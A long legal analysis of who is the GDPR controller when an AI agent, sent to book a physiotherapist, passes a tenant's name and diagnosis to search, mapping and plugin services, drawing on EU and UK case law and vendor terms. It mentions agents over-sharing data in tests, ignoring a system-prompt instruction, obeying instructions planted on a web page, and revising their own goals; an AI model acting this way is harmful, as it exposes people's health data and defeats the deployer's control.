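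Regulators' opinions do not bind courts, though, so it matters how judges have treated organisations that started a process without fully controlling it. The closest judgments from the EU's Court of Justice concern a social media button, a pandemic app, a landlord's archive and advertising leaflets.

### A "Like" button

Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. Whenever someone opened the site, their browser sent personal data to Facebook Ireland, whether or not they clicked the button, had a Facebook account or knew what was happening. A consumer association sued the shop. The German court asked whether the shop could be a controller when it had no influence over what happened to the data.

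In *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an online shop that had embedded Facebook's "Like" button on its website could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and transmitting it. The shop had a "decisive influence" over the transmission, which would not have occurred without the button, and it hoped to gain publicity for its goods. It was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it determined neither the purposes nor the means of that processing. The case arose under the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR's definition of a controller is essentially the same.

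The charity's position is worse than the shop's in one respect, because the charity held Maria's file and its agent copied details out of it. Fashion ID could be a controller even without access to the data that went to Facebook. The search company would not have received Maria's diagnosis from the charity without the agent, and the search served the charity's own purpose. *Fashion ID* therefore supports holding the charity responsible for sending the data. Responsibility for the search company's later use of the data must be assessed separately and depends on that company's own role.

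The Court's reasoning in Fashion ID is harder to apply to the booking plugin. The Court stressed that Fashion ID had embedded the button while fully aware that it collected and transmitted visitors' data. A charity that connects a search tool and a mapping tool knows equally well that they send out queries and locations. But Fashion ID also knew that the data was going to Facebook, while the charity knew only that its agent might find some booking service.

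The German court also worried that a duty to inform visitors might amount to a ban on embedding other companies' content, because a website operator does not know what a third party will do with visitors' data and so cannot tell them. The Court of Justice of the European Union imposed the duty anyway, though only for the collection and transmission of the data. Agents make this practical problem worse, but a charity that cannot say where its agent will send tenants' data is unlikely to get much sympathy for the same complaint.

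### An app that nobody approved

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case closer to the plugin problem in *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023). In March 2020, Lithuania's national public health centre told a company that it had been chosen to create an app for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. The centre's staff helped decide which questions the app would ask. The centre never signed a contract, bought the app or authorised its release, but the app still appeared in Google's and Apple's app stores. It was used by 3,802 people, who entered details such as their names, addresses and personal identification numbers.

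Lithuania's data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The centre argued that the company was the only controller, and the company argued that it had merely followed the centre's instructions.

The Court held that whether an organisation in the centre's position is a controller depends on whether it actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing, for its own purposes. It can be a controller even if it processed no data itself, gave no written instructions, never expressly agreed to the specific operations and was never formally named as the controller. However, the Court held that the centre would not be the controller of the processing that resulted from the app's release if it had expressly objected before the release.

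This answers much of the objection about the plugin. The charity set the purpose, chose the agent and gave it access to the directory, and the judgment does not require it to have approved each recipient. Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the case as the first in which the Court's Grand Chamber dealt with responsibility for AI tools' use of personal data, although the judgment never mentions AI. That reading may be generous, because the case concerned a questionnaire app that asked the questions its makers had given it, while an agent can do far more that the organisation using it does not expect.

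The Court of Justice of the European Union also dealt with processors in that judgment. A regulator can fine a controller for what its processor did on its behalf, with three exceptions:

- The processor used the data for its own purposes.
- It processed the data in a way that was incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements that the controller had set.
- It acted in such a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

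In those situations, Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes the processor a controller for that processing.

These exceptions move responsibility to another organisation, so they do not help a charity that runs the agent itself. The agent is not the charity's processor, and nobody else could take on the responsibility. This is so even if the charity argues that it sent the agent to find an appointment, not to tell a search engine about a tenant's illness.

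If a supplier runs the agent as a service, the charity has more arguments available. If their contract limits the agent to approved services and the supplier gives it access to a public directory without asking, the charity could argue that the supplier went beyond what they had agreed. It could hardly argue this if the contract did not specify which services the agent may use.

### Fault without a person at fault

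A regulator that wants to fine the charity has to show fault as well. The Court of Justice's leading case on this is *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). Berlin's data protection authority had fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.4 million, mainly for failing to make sure that it regularly erased tenants' data it no longer needed. A Berlin court stopped the proceedings because it read German law as allowing a regulator to fine a company only for an offence that could be attributed to an identified representative of the company.

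The Court of Justice rejected that condition. A company answers for infringements by its managers and by anyone else who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, and the regulator does not have to identify the individual. The regulator does have to establish that the company infringed the rules intentionally or negligently. This requirement is met if the company "could not be unaware" that its conduct infringed the rules, whether or not it knew. Its management need not have known about the conduct.

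So a regulator would not need to work out whether the caseworker, the developer who turned off approvals or the charity's director was to blame. But the Court was talking about persons who act for a company, and an AI agent is not a person. The German law firm Heuking (2023) noted that the Court also did not explain how to establish a company's intention or negligence separately from a human being's conduct.

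When an agent sends personal data to an outside service, the natural place to look for fault is in the decisions people made beforehand. They gave the agent the whole tenant file when it needed only a district and a specialism, let it use any plugin in a directory, and perhaps never looked at what it sent. These choices are harder to defend now that agents have over-shared so often in the published tests. A charity that now connects an agent to health data without checking its calls would struggle to argue that it could not have known the agent might over-share.

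A charity that had limited the agent's access and tested it before one unexpected call would have a much better defence against a fine. It would still be the controller, and the regulator could reprimand it or order it to change the system.

### When the agent ignores its instructions

Suppose the charity had told the agent never to send a diagnosis to an outside service, and the agent sent one anyway. The charity could make an argument similar to the one an employer made in *juris*, a case named after a German company that sells access to legal information. juris kept sending a man advertising leaflets after he objected to its marketing, even when he repeated his objection. When he claimed compensation, juris replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had not followed instructions.

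In 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a controller can escape liability for a breach by an employee only if it proves that no failure in its own data protection duties caused the damage. Under Article 29 of the GDPR, people who work under a controller's authority may process personal data only on its instructions, and Article 32(4) requires the controller to take steps to ensure that they do. The controller must therefore make sure that its staff apply its instructions correctly.

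These articles are about people, so they do not apply directly to an agent that disregards its prompt, but the reasoning fits at least as well. If juris could not rely on having instructed an employee who could understand the instruction and its consequences, the charity can hardly rely on a sentence in a system prompt. The tests of privacy prompts also showed that such sentences are unreliable.

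Although the charity cannot retrain the model as an employer can train its staff, it can control the agent in ways that employers can rarely control people. It can withhold the diagnosis from the agent, or have ordinary software block a call before it is sent.

Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024), a law firm's commentary on *juris*, says an employer can at most still argue that the employee acted outside their duties and on their own account. The Court did not have to address that argument in *juris*, but the UK Supreme Court has addressed a similar one.

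### The employee with a grudge

Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. In November 2013, Morrisons asked him to send its payroll data to the company's outside auditors. He did so but also kept a copy, which he uploaded to a public file-sharing website a few months later. He then sent the file anonymously to three newspapers, one of which alerted Morrisons. Skelton went to prison, and some of the employees whose data he had published sued the company.

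The trial judge found that Morrisons was not directly responsible but was vicariously liable, meaning that it had to answer for its employee's wrong without having done wrong itself. The Court of Appeal agreed. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). An employer is vicariously liable when the wrong is closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do. Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business, and the opportunity his job gave him was not enough to make Morrisons liable.

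The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, makes a similar distinction in its Guidelines 07/2020. It presumes that an organisation controls what its staff do with personal data as part of its activities, except when an employee takes data for private purposes.

An agent that goes off course differs from Skelton, who had reasons of his own, because software has no purposes that the law recognises. The agent's aim was the one the caseworker gave it. Even its worst decision, to search with Maria's name and diagnosis, was a clumsy attempt to carry out the charity's task. The ICO does not expect agentic systems to have intent within the next two to five years. Engineers may sometimes describe an agent as pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, but this would not mean that the agent had private purposes outside its work.

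Skelton became a data controller in his own right once he took the payroll data for himself, so the employees could still hold him responsible after Morrisons had won. If a court excused the charity because its agent had gone too far, Maria would have no equivalent wrongdoer to hold responsible.

Vicarious liability is probably the wrong doctrine for AI agents, because it makes one person answer for another's wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit a wrong in law. The charity's case would depend on its own duties as controller. For a careful deployer, the more useful part of *Morrison* is therefore the trial judge's finding that the company was not directly responsible for the leak.

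The comparison with Skelton does apply to people who misuse or manipulate an agent. If a caseworker used the charity's agent to find out where a former partner lives, she would be pursuing her own ends and might well become a controller. The charity would still have to show that it had protected its files properly. If an outsider planted instructions on a web page that made the agent send him tenants' data, he too would be pursuing his own ends, and the charity would again have to answer for its security.

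The AEPD warns that unqualified staff are tempted to build agents outside their organisation's policies because the tools are easy to use. A caseworker who sets up her own agent against the rules, to get through the charity's work faster, is still acting in the course of the charity's business. Under *Deutsche Wohnen* and *juris*, the charity would have difficulty denying responsibility for what she did.

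British courts may take the judgments in *Deutsche Wohnen*, *juris* and the Lithuanian case into account, but are not bound by them, because all three came after Brexit took full effect. A different answer in Britain seems unlikely, since the UK GDPR defines a controller in the same way and the ICO's position is close to the AEPD's.

### Do agents break the law's assumptions?

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen think that laws such as the GDPR were written for a different kind of machine. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in September 2026, they describe a growing mismatch between autonomous agents and the foundations of these laws.

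They argue, for example, that the distinction between personal and non-personal data breaks down when an agent draws on everything in its context, and that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine in advance what an agent will set out to do.

These problems are serious, particularly the one about purposes, but they mostly concern whether a controller can comply, and they do not show that there is no controller. If the charity cannot state in advance what its agent will use tenants' data for, it may have no lawful way to run the agent on their files. It would be odd to conclude instead that the charity may run the agent and nobody is responsible. Wherever the line between personal and non-personal data falls, a search query containing Maria's name and diagnosis is personal data.

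In part of their critique, Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen describe agents that revise their own goals. The controller is whoever determines the purposes of the processing, so an agent that sets new purposes might seem to leave no one as controller.

In Maria's case, the charity's agent had only one purpose, booking a physiotherapist, and it chose only the steps. But a different agent might have the standing task of improving tenants' lives and, after some months, begin compiling health profiles of them from their emails. Nobody at the charity would have determined the purpose of that profiling, and one could say the charity influenced it only in a loose sense.

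A court would probably still treat the charity as the controller. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads the definition broadly to give people effective and complete protection. If the profiles had no controller, tenants would have no protection, and organisations would have a perverse incentive to supervise their agents as little as possible, because deciding less would reduce what they answered for. This is a prediction, though, and the Lithuanian case differs in that the health centre knew what its app was for.

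Small organisations have a different and perhaps better complaint. The charity did not train the model, cannot inspect it and may not employ a single programmer, yet the law treats the agent's choices as the charity's own. The ICO has some sympathy with this, and expects suppliers to practise good governance before they sell an agent and to make sure that it suits their customers and the tasks it will perform. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that joint controllers need not be equally responsible. These are reasons to hold other companies responsible as well, but the charity remains responsible because it alone knew Maria and decided to give an agent her file.

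### How the charity's defences would fare

The argument for holding the charity responsible rests on a definition and on analogies, and the analogies fit some versions of the case better than others. None of the EU judgments was about an agent, and neither the AEPD nor the ICO was deciding a case. A court or regulator somewhere may have ruled on a tool call that an agent chose for itself, but the argument does not rely on such a ruling.

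The charity could hardly argue that it didn't disclose the data sent in the search. It connected a search tool to an agent that could read Maria's file, and anyone who connects a search tool knows it sends queries to a search company. The same is true of the map request. The booking plugin call is more open to dispute, and the outcome would depend on what the charity had done beforehand.

| What the charity had done | Its best argument about the plugin | Likely result |
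|---|---|---|
| Connected the agent to a public directory and set no limits | Nobody at the charity chose this recipient | The charity is the controller, and a regulator could readily call it negligent |
| Told the agent in its prompt not to send diagnoses to outside services | The agent ignored a clear instruction | The charity is the controller; the instruction helps little unless the charity tested whether it worked |
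| Had its own software block unlisted services, tested the block, and suffered an unexpected failure | The charity took reasonable care | The charity is the controller, but has a good defence against a fine |
| Hired a supplier whose contract allowed only approved services, and the supplier opened the directory without asking | The supplier left the agreed framework | The supplier may be the controller of this disclosure |

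The charity's position gets stronger the more it restricts what the agent can do, rather than just telling it what to do. But it has a good chance of showing that someone else made the disclosure only in the last version, and even then a regulator would want to know whether it had chosen its supplier carefully.

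## What legal role do the tool provider and the model provider have?

The charity made the disclosures about Maria, but the companies that received her data also have duties, which depend on whether each company is a processor or a controller. A processor needs a contract with the charity and may use Maria's diagnosis only as the charity instructs. A controller answers to Maria for its own use of the diagnosis, and the charity needs a legal ground for sharing it with that company. The same company can be a processor for one operation and a controller for another.

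### The AEPD's list of situations

The AEPD goes through the calls an agent might make and assigns the outside service a role in each.

| What the agent does | Example | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches information that is not personal, with nothing to link the request to a user | Opening hours, asset prices | None |
| Sends material that is not personal for the service to work on | A text for translation | None, or processor if the service links the request to a user, for instance to remember earlier exchanges |
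| Sends personal data for the service to work on as part of the deployer's task | The same kinds of service, with personal data in the request | Processor |
| Fetches personal data from another body | An employee's billing details from a car rental company | Controller |
| Delivers personal data to a body with its own purposes | A clinic sends treatment costs to the patient's insurer | Controller |
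| Runs as a complete service supplied by another company | The travel agency | Processor |

If the agent runs entirely on the organisation's own computers and calls nobody, there is no other party to classify.

A translation service and an insurer can receive nearly the same tool call, containing the same name and diagnosis, but the translation service translates the text for the charity, while the insurer settles claims for itself. The physiotherapy practice is like the insurer because it will treat Maria and keep patient records under its own obligations. The booking plugin works for the charity if it only passes the referral note to the practice, but it has its own purposes if it also opens a customer account for Maria and sends her offers.

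The search company would have had no role under data protection law if the agent had left Maria's name and diagnosis out of the query and the company could not have linked the query to the caseworker.

### Article 28 and services picked at run time

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and it needs a written contract with each. The contract must describe the processing and the data, bind the processor to the controller's documented instructions, and cover matters such as security, audits and what happens to the data when the service ends. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in a sub-processor, meaning another company that does part of the work. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the controller about each change in advance so that the controller can object.

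Standard terms can satisfy these rules. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines allow a processor to offer a ready-made service, as long as the controller receives a detailed description and actively approves it. A small charity will not renegotiate Microsoft's terms, but it can read them and decide against the service.

PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that Microsoft has shortened the notice it gives before some new AI sub-processors start work. For most new sub-processors, the notice period had been at least six months. Customers use that time to assess the new sub-processor and, if they object, to leave. An agent that picks a plugin at run time leaves no time for this review; the charity's agent found its booking plugin and sent it a diagnosis within minutes.

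The agent might accept the plugin's terms itself, by ticking a box. The AEPD warns that agents could give consent or enter into contracts for their users by mistake or because of an attack, and it does not want them to consent automatically without some control. It also sees an opportunity for agents to check many suppliers' terms continuously, which few organisations manage by hand. A charity could reasonably have software reject every service that offers no Article 28 contract. But a contract is only part of the requirement, and someone still has to judge whether an unknown operator's guarantees are sufficient.

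The charity gains little by arguing over whether the plugin operator is a processor or a controller. If the operator is a processor, the charity sent it health data without the contract that Article 28 requires. If it is a controller, Article 28 does not apply, but the charity has given a diagnosis to an independent company and needs both a legal basis for doing so and an exception to the ban on processing special category data.

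If the charity buys the whole agent as a service, a tool that processes Maria's data for the supplier is probably a sub-processor. A supplier whose agent can choose any tool in a public directory would be adding sub-processors that the charity never had a chance to refuse.

The AEPD also expects the controller to document its data flows and identify each third party and its role. The controller can't do that in advance for a recipient the agent hasn't found yet, unless the deployer has limited which recipients the agent can choose.

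### What search and mapping companies put in their terms

Under the AEPD's list, a search company would be a processor if it handled Maria's query only for the charity. Microsoft, at least, does not offer its search service on that basis. Its terms for Web IQ, a search service for applications that include language models, describe Microsoft and the customer as "independent data controllers, and not joint controllers". Microsoft may collect the requests, the time they were sent, the user's IP address and the results. It handles this data under the Bing section of its general privacy statement, and the terms set no fixed retention period.

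Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025), which cover a service that feeds search results to a customer's model, state that Microsoft "is not Customer's data processor". The service falls outside the Data Protection Addendum, the contract that covers Microsoft's processing of customers' data in most of its business products. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* state that the addendum also does not apply to any use of Bing within another product, and that using Bing grounding in Microsoft's AI development platform sends customer data outside the customer's "compliance and Geo boundary". A charity could therefore have a good processor contract for its model but lose that contract's protection each time the model searches the web.

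Google took a similar approach to maps. In the July 2025 version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, prompts that draw on Google Maps do not count as customer data. Google keeps them and uses them to provide and improve its products, under terms that treat Google and the customer each as a controller. If the charity's mapping company has similar terms, it can use Maria's address to improve its products.

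### What plugin directories promise

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users who enable an app in ChatGPT "authorize and instruct" OpenAI to send it data. The app's own terms then apply, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for the data unless it owns the app. This wording is consistent with OpenAI acting as a processor that passes data on at its customer's request. OpenAI also makes users responsible for what its agents share on their behalf, and tells them in capital letters not to enable an app before reviewing its terms and privacy policy. An agent that chooses apps by itself does not review these documents unless someone has made it do so.

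OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) allow an app's developer to use a request only as far as necessary to respond to it, follow its instructions or comply with the law. This duty resembles a processor's, but the developer owes it to OpenAI, and it gives the charity no right to instruct or audit the developer. OpenAI and the developer agree that neither processes data for the other. The developer's role towards its users depends on its own terms, so the charity would have to read those too.

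These rules also focus on the user. The developer must show the user a privacy notice and use sensitive data only in ways the user would reasonably expect. Here the user is the caseworker, so Maria sees no notice. OpenAI bans apps from handling protected health information, but it uses the US legal definition, which covers data held by healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. A European housing charity's tenant file would fall outside that definition.

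Anthropic's directory policy comes closer to protecting someone like Maria, because it requires listed software to protect the privacy of third parties as well as users. A tool may collect only the data it needs to function from the user's context, and may not collect extraneous conversation data, even for logging. Anthropic's developer terms require a privacy policy and an indemnity, but do not assign anyone the role of controller or processor. Anthropic may test listed software but is not obliged to monitor it. It also says that its "verified" label is not a security audit, and that any listed tool is eligible to be suggested in a user's chat. A listing is some evidence that a tool is respectable, but it does not replace an Article 28 contract.

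### When a recipient uses the data for itself

A company's terms alone do not decide its legal role. In its August 2024 consultation, *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the British regulator, the ICO, looked at who has "genuine, real-life influence and control" over the processing. So a company that calls itself a processor becomes a controller once it uses the data for its own purposes, in line with Article 28(10).

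The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, its December 2024 consultation response, treats a developer that processes data for its own purposes, such as training its models, as a controller for that processing, whoever else benefits. It rejects some respondents' argument that a developer could improve its models with customers' data and remain a processor because customers would benefit from better models. In one of the ICO's worked scenarios, a processor may train its base model on what people type only if its customer agrees to a transfer between separate controllers. The charity would then have to justify giving tenants' diagnoses to a company for training, and it is hard to see how it could.

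The same reasoning applies to a search company that uses Maria's query to choose advertisements, or a booking service that builds a marketing list of patients. Such uses are not automatically unlawful. The AEPD accepts that a supplier's additional processing, for purposes such as retraining or security, may be legitimate, but it expects the deployer to have examined it.

Whether a model provider trains on prompts often depends on the type of account. Anthropic does not train on data from its Team and Enterprise plans, and trains on consumers' data only if they opt in. By default, OpenAI does not train on data that Enterprise, Edu and Business customers access through apps. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) made Google a processor for prompts to its paid services. On the free services, Google could use prompts to improve its products and have human reviewers read them.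 In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the paid terms applied to everyone. Even under the paid terms, usage details such as IP addresses came under controller terms, and the current version keeps that arrangement.

### Is the model provider a joint controller?

The AEPD and the ICO lean toward different views of the model provider's legal role when it does its ordinary work of reading the context and returning text or a tool call. The AEPD would normally treat a language model service that receives personal data as a processor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026) likewise refers to personal data that the company processes on behalf of business and developer customers.

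The ICO thinks joint control is more likely for "closed-access" models, which customers can use but cannot inspect or fundamentally modify. The developer has chosen the training data, the architecture and the safety measures, and these choices partly determine how the model processes data once deployed. A customer that can neither understand nor change these choices may not control all of the processing. The developer can still be a processor if it gives the customer enough information to verify compliance and the customer has real influence.

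Only 16 organisations and individuals responded. Developers accepted that they were controllers when they trained their models, but mostly said that they were processors afterwards, because their customers decide what to use the models for. One trade body feared that the stronger party in a joint arrangement would push its duties onto the weaker one. The ICO kept its position and added that joint controllers can divide the duties between them.

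The developers have the better argument about Maria's appointment. The model provider had no interest in whether she saw a physiotherapist, and most complicated software limits what its customers can do with it. The ICO's view is more persuasive for decisions the provider makes for its own purposes. For example, OpenAI may keep its abuse-monitoring logs beyond the usual 30 days if reasonably necessary to protect its services or third parties from harm. That looks more like OpenAI's purpose than the charity's, so OpenAI may well be a controller for those logs.

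Neither regulator has analysed the case of an agent that chooses its own recipients. The 2024 consultation mentions plugins and agents as parts of the supply chain, but none of its scenarios includes an agent. In January 2026 the ICO listed the allocation of roles in that chain among the novel risks of agentic AI, and in June it announced that it would work on dedicated guidance.

### Joint control with a tool provider

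The Court of Justice held in the Lithuanian app case that two organisations can be joint controllers without a formal arrangement. In one scenario from the ICO, a company hires a consultancy to analyse the queries people type into its application. The consultancy is a processor if it follows the company's instructions, but could be a joint controller if those instructions are high-level and it uses a lot of its own judgement.

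Agents tend to make high-level requests. If the charity's agent asks for "a physiotherapist this week" and the plugin's own agent decides which practices to approach and what to tell them about Maria, the plugin's operator starts to look like a joint controller, unlike the operator of a plugin that only enters a name in a calendar. The fields on the operator's form matter too, because the ICO counts choosing which categories of data to process among the overarching decisions that make someone a controller. An operator that makes the diagnosis a compulsory field has made part of that choice for everyone who uses the form.

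The search is harder to classify. By analogy with *Fashion ID*, the charity and the search company could be joint controllers for sending and collecting the query. A company that only sells search results could fairly reply that it never asked for Maria's name. But Microsoft gets more than a fee from Web IQ. Unless it grants a waiver, customers must report which results their application used and which of those the user acted on, within 15 minutes of each response. The reports need not contain anything about Maria, but a similar exchange of benefits counted against the shop in *Fashion ID*, so a court might disregard the words "not joint controllers".

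### Sending a code instead of a name

If the charity replaced Maria's name with a case number, some recipients might have no legal role. The Court of Justice dealt with coded data in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had asked a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors for comments and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a code in place of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

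The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. It remained personal for the SRB, which held the key. Whether it was personal for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte had means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the commenters. However, the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects their data, and the Court assessed that duty from the SRB's perspective. The SRB therefore had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

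A search about "tenant 4471" and multiple sclerosis would therefore still be personal data for the charity, though it might not be for the search company. The GDPR would apply to the charity's search, and the charity would have to include the search company in what it tells Maria.

The SRB's staff prepared a defined set of comments, whereas an agent writes new text for every call. It may leave out her name but include a street, an age and the day of a hospital appointment, which together identify her. Replacing her name with a case number would not hide her identity in the map request, where her address identifies her, and would not work for the practice, which needs her real name. The model provider would still receive her name unless the charity's software replaced it before the file entered the model's context.

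### The roles in Maria K.'s case

This section assigns legal roles on the assumption that the charity runs the agent itself, has a business account with the model provider, and uses search and mapping services on terms like Microsoft's and Google's.

| Company | Most likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Processor when it generates the tool calls | Controller for any training and perhaps for abuse logs; the ICO might consider it a joint controller |
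| Search company | Controller of the query it keeps | Joint controller with the charity for the transmission; processor if it accepted an Article 28 contract and did not reuse queries |
| US mapping company | Controller of the address it keeps | Processor, on the same conditions |
| Operator of the plugin directory | None, if the agent only looked up a listing | Processor or controller if the referral note also passed through its servers |
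| Plugin operator | Uncertain: processor if it only passes on the booking | Controller if it keeps the note for its own purposes; joint controller if it helps decide who receives the diagnosis |
| Physiotherapy practice | Controller of its patient records | Very little |

If the plugin operator is a controller, Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires it to tell Maria within a month that it obtained her data from someone else. It would also have to answer any deletion request from her itself, whereas a processor would refer the request to the charity. Until somebody finds the operator and reads its terms, Maria does not know whether the operator or the charity should be writing to her.

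## Does the answer change when a private person uses the agent?

Maria's daughter asked her phone for the same thing the caseworker asked for, and her agent made the same three calls. But the GDPR does not apply to what people do with personal data in their purely private lives, so the daughter probably has no duties under it. The company that runs her agent has no such exemption and is the party most likely to answer for the disclosures, though the case against it is less settled than the case against the charity.

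### What the household exemption covers

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR excludes processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The British provision, *Article 2 Material scope*, uses almost the same words. *Recital 18*, an explanatory note in the GDPR reproduced by the DPO Centre, adds that the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial activity. It lists letters, address books and social networking as examples of personal or household activity. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption*, people also lose the exemption if they make the data public.

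The Court of Justice set the limits of the exemption in two cases about people who had acted from home. Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish. In 1998 she put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues, including some of their phone numbers. She also mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. She was fined 4,000 kronor, about €450. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), states that the foot injury was health data and that publishing it was not a purely personal activity. According to the passage of the judgment quoted by Out-Law News, the exemption covers private and family life but not publication to "an indefinite number of people".

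František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under his eaves after repeated attacks on his family and home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and it helped identify two suspects after somebody broke a window. One of the suspects complained, and the Czech regulator found that Ryneš had broken data protection law. In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the Court read the exemption for "purely personal or household" activity narrowly, partly because of the word "purely". A camera that covers even part of a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting, so the exemption did not apply.

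Two points in the same judgment help private users. Letters and address books stay exempt even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. The Court also said that Ryneš's interest in protecting his family could still count when a court decided whether his recording was lawful, so someone who loses the exemption has not necessarily broken the law.

### Is Maria's daughter exempt?

One could argue from *Ryneš* that the household exemption does not cover the daughter, because her agent sent a diagnosis outside the household to three companies, one of them in an unknown country. But letters leave the household too. Few people would expect her to comply with the GDPR before emailing a physiotherapist about her mother's illness, and the agent's referral note is close to that email. A web search is less like a letter, but she could have typed the same query herself for the same family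 reason, and it does not make the diagnosis public.

In *A Matter of (Joint) control*, a legal study of Google Assistant, van Mil and Quintais (2022) list what the European Data Protection Board would weigh in deciding whether the exemption applies: the relationship between the user and the person whose data is processed, the scale or frequency of the processing, and the harm it could do. If a daughter makes one appointment for her mother, the relationship and scale favour exemption, but the possible harm counts against it because the data is a diagnosis. On balance, she is probably exempt. When the study was written, the Court had never ruled on the exemption for someone using a virtual assistant.

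The daughter could lose the exemption through something the agent does. Suppose it asks for recommendations on a public patients' forum and includes Maria's name and illness. An agent in the Meta team's tests did something similar when it pasted a couple's names into a forum post that was meant to be anonymous. Publication of that kind took Lindqvist outside the exemption. Van Mil and Quintais read the case law as depending on the facts of the processing, not on whether its purpose was domestic, so it may not help the daughter that she only wanted an appointment. Without the exemption, she would face the same question as the charity but have no data protection officer to ask. A court might avoid that result by finding that the company, not she, determined the posting.

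Using a personal phone does not make an activity personal either. If the caseworker had given her request to a consumer agent on her own phone, she would still have been doing the charity's work, so the exemption would not cover her.

### Four possible answers

If the daughter is exempt, someone could still answer the question of who disclosed Maria's data in four ways:

- The daughter did, because she gave the task and opened her mailbox to the agent.
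- The agent company did, as a controller, because it designed how the agent chooses tools and what it sends them.
- The agent company sent the data, but only as a processor for the daughter.
- Nobody did, as far as the GDPR is concerned.

In everyday language, it is reasonable to say that the daughter disclosed her mother's data, because she chose to use the agent to get her mother an appointment, much as the charity chose to use one. Van Mil and Quintais reach a similar view about a man, Bob, who asks his room-mate Alice's smart speaker to play a song. Alice is arguably a joint controller for collecting Bob's data and sending it to the music service, because she chose the device and left it running, but the household exemption arguably covers her.

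They also report an objection from the legal scholar Silvia De Conca. She argues that owners have far less power than manufacturers and may not understand how the device works, so treating them as joint controllers ignores who makes the decisions. Her objection is stronger for agents, because the daughter never saw the search query, whereas Alice could hear Bob ask for the song. The objection matters most when the exemption doesn't apply, because joint controllers can each be liable for the whole damage. Maria could then claim the full amount from her daughter, who would have to recover the company's share herself.

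### The agent company as controller

The household exemption protects only the private person. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers or processors "which provide the means" for private processing. The recital does not specify whether a particular company is a controller or a processor.

The argument for calling the agent company a controller is that the daughter decided very little. She wrote one sentence, while the company chose the model, wrote its standing instructions, and decided which services the agent could find and when it should stop and ask her. If determining the means includes deciding how recipients are picked, the company did much more of that than she did.

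Simpler assistants raised the same issue. When someone asked Google Assistant for a song without naming a music service, a recommendation algorithm matched the request to one. Van Mil and Quintais conclude that Google was a controller for the data it processed to carry out a request. They tentatively conclude that Google and an outside service such as Spotify were joint controllers for collecting the data and passing it to that service, and that each was the sole controller of its own later use. Spotify had deliberately built its connection to the assistant and put it through Google's review. A plugin operator does much the same when it applies for a place in an agent company's directory, so it too might share responsibility for the transmission, at least if the same company runs the agent.

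The company can reply that it had no purpose of its own in Maria's appointment. That was a good argument when the charity was the customer, and the AEPD would normally treat a company that supplies a complete agent to an organisation as a processor. It does seem odd that the supplier's legal role should change because a different person typed the request, when the software and the task are the same.

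I think the difference lies in how much control the customer has, since the company's role depends on who really controls the processing. A charity can choose the tools, insist on a processor contract and ask for the logs, and its legal duties give it a reason to. A consumer accepts the standard terms and can change only what the settings menu allows. This is a difference of degree, though, and a company that let its users decide which services could receive which data would have a better claim to be a processor.

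Controller status would also place heavy demands on the company. It would need its own legal basis for sending Maria's data and, because of the diagnosis, an exception to the ban on processing special category data. Maria has not given it explicit consent, and no other exception obviously fits. The same problem would arise for every illness mentioned in any mailbox connected to an agent. Courts may hesitate to accept that consequence. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the Court of Justice said that a search engine must comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". That limit could soften the duty, but van Mil and Quintais find it unclear what the phrase requires.

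### The agent company as the daughter's processor

WhatsApp has already made this argument to the Irish regulator. Users could let the app read their address books to find which of their contacts also used WhatsApp, and those address books included the numbers of people who did not. The Journal (2021) reported that WhatsApp claimed to handle these non-users' numbers only as a processor on behalf of its users.

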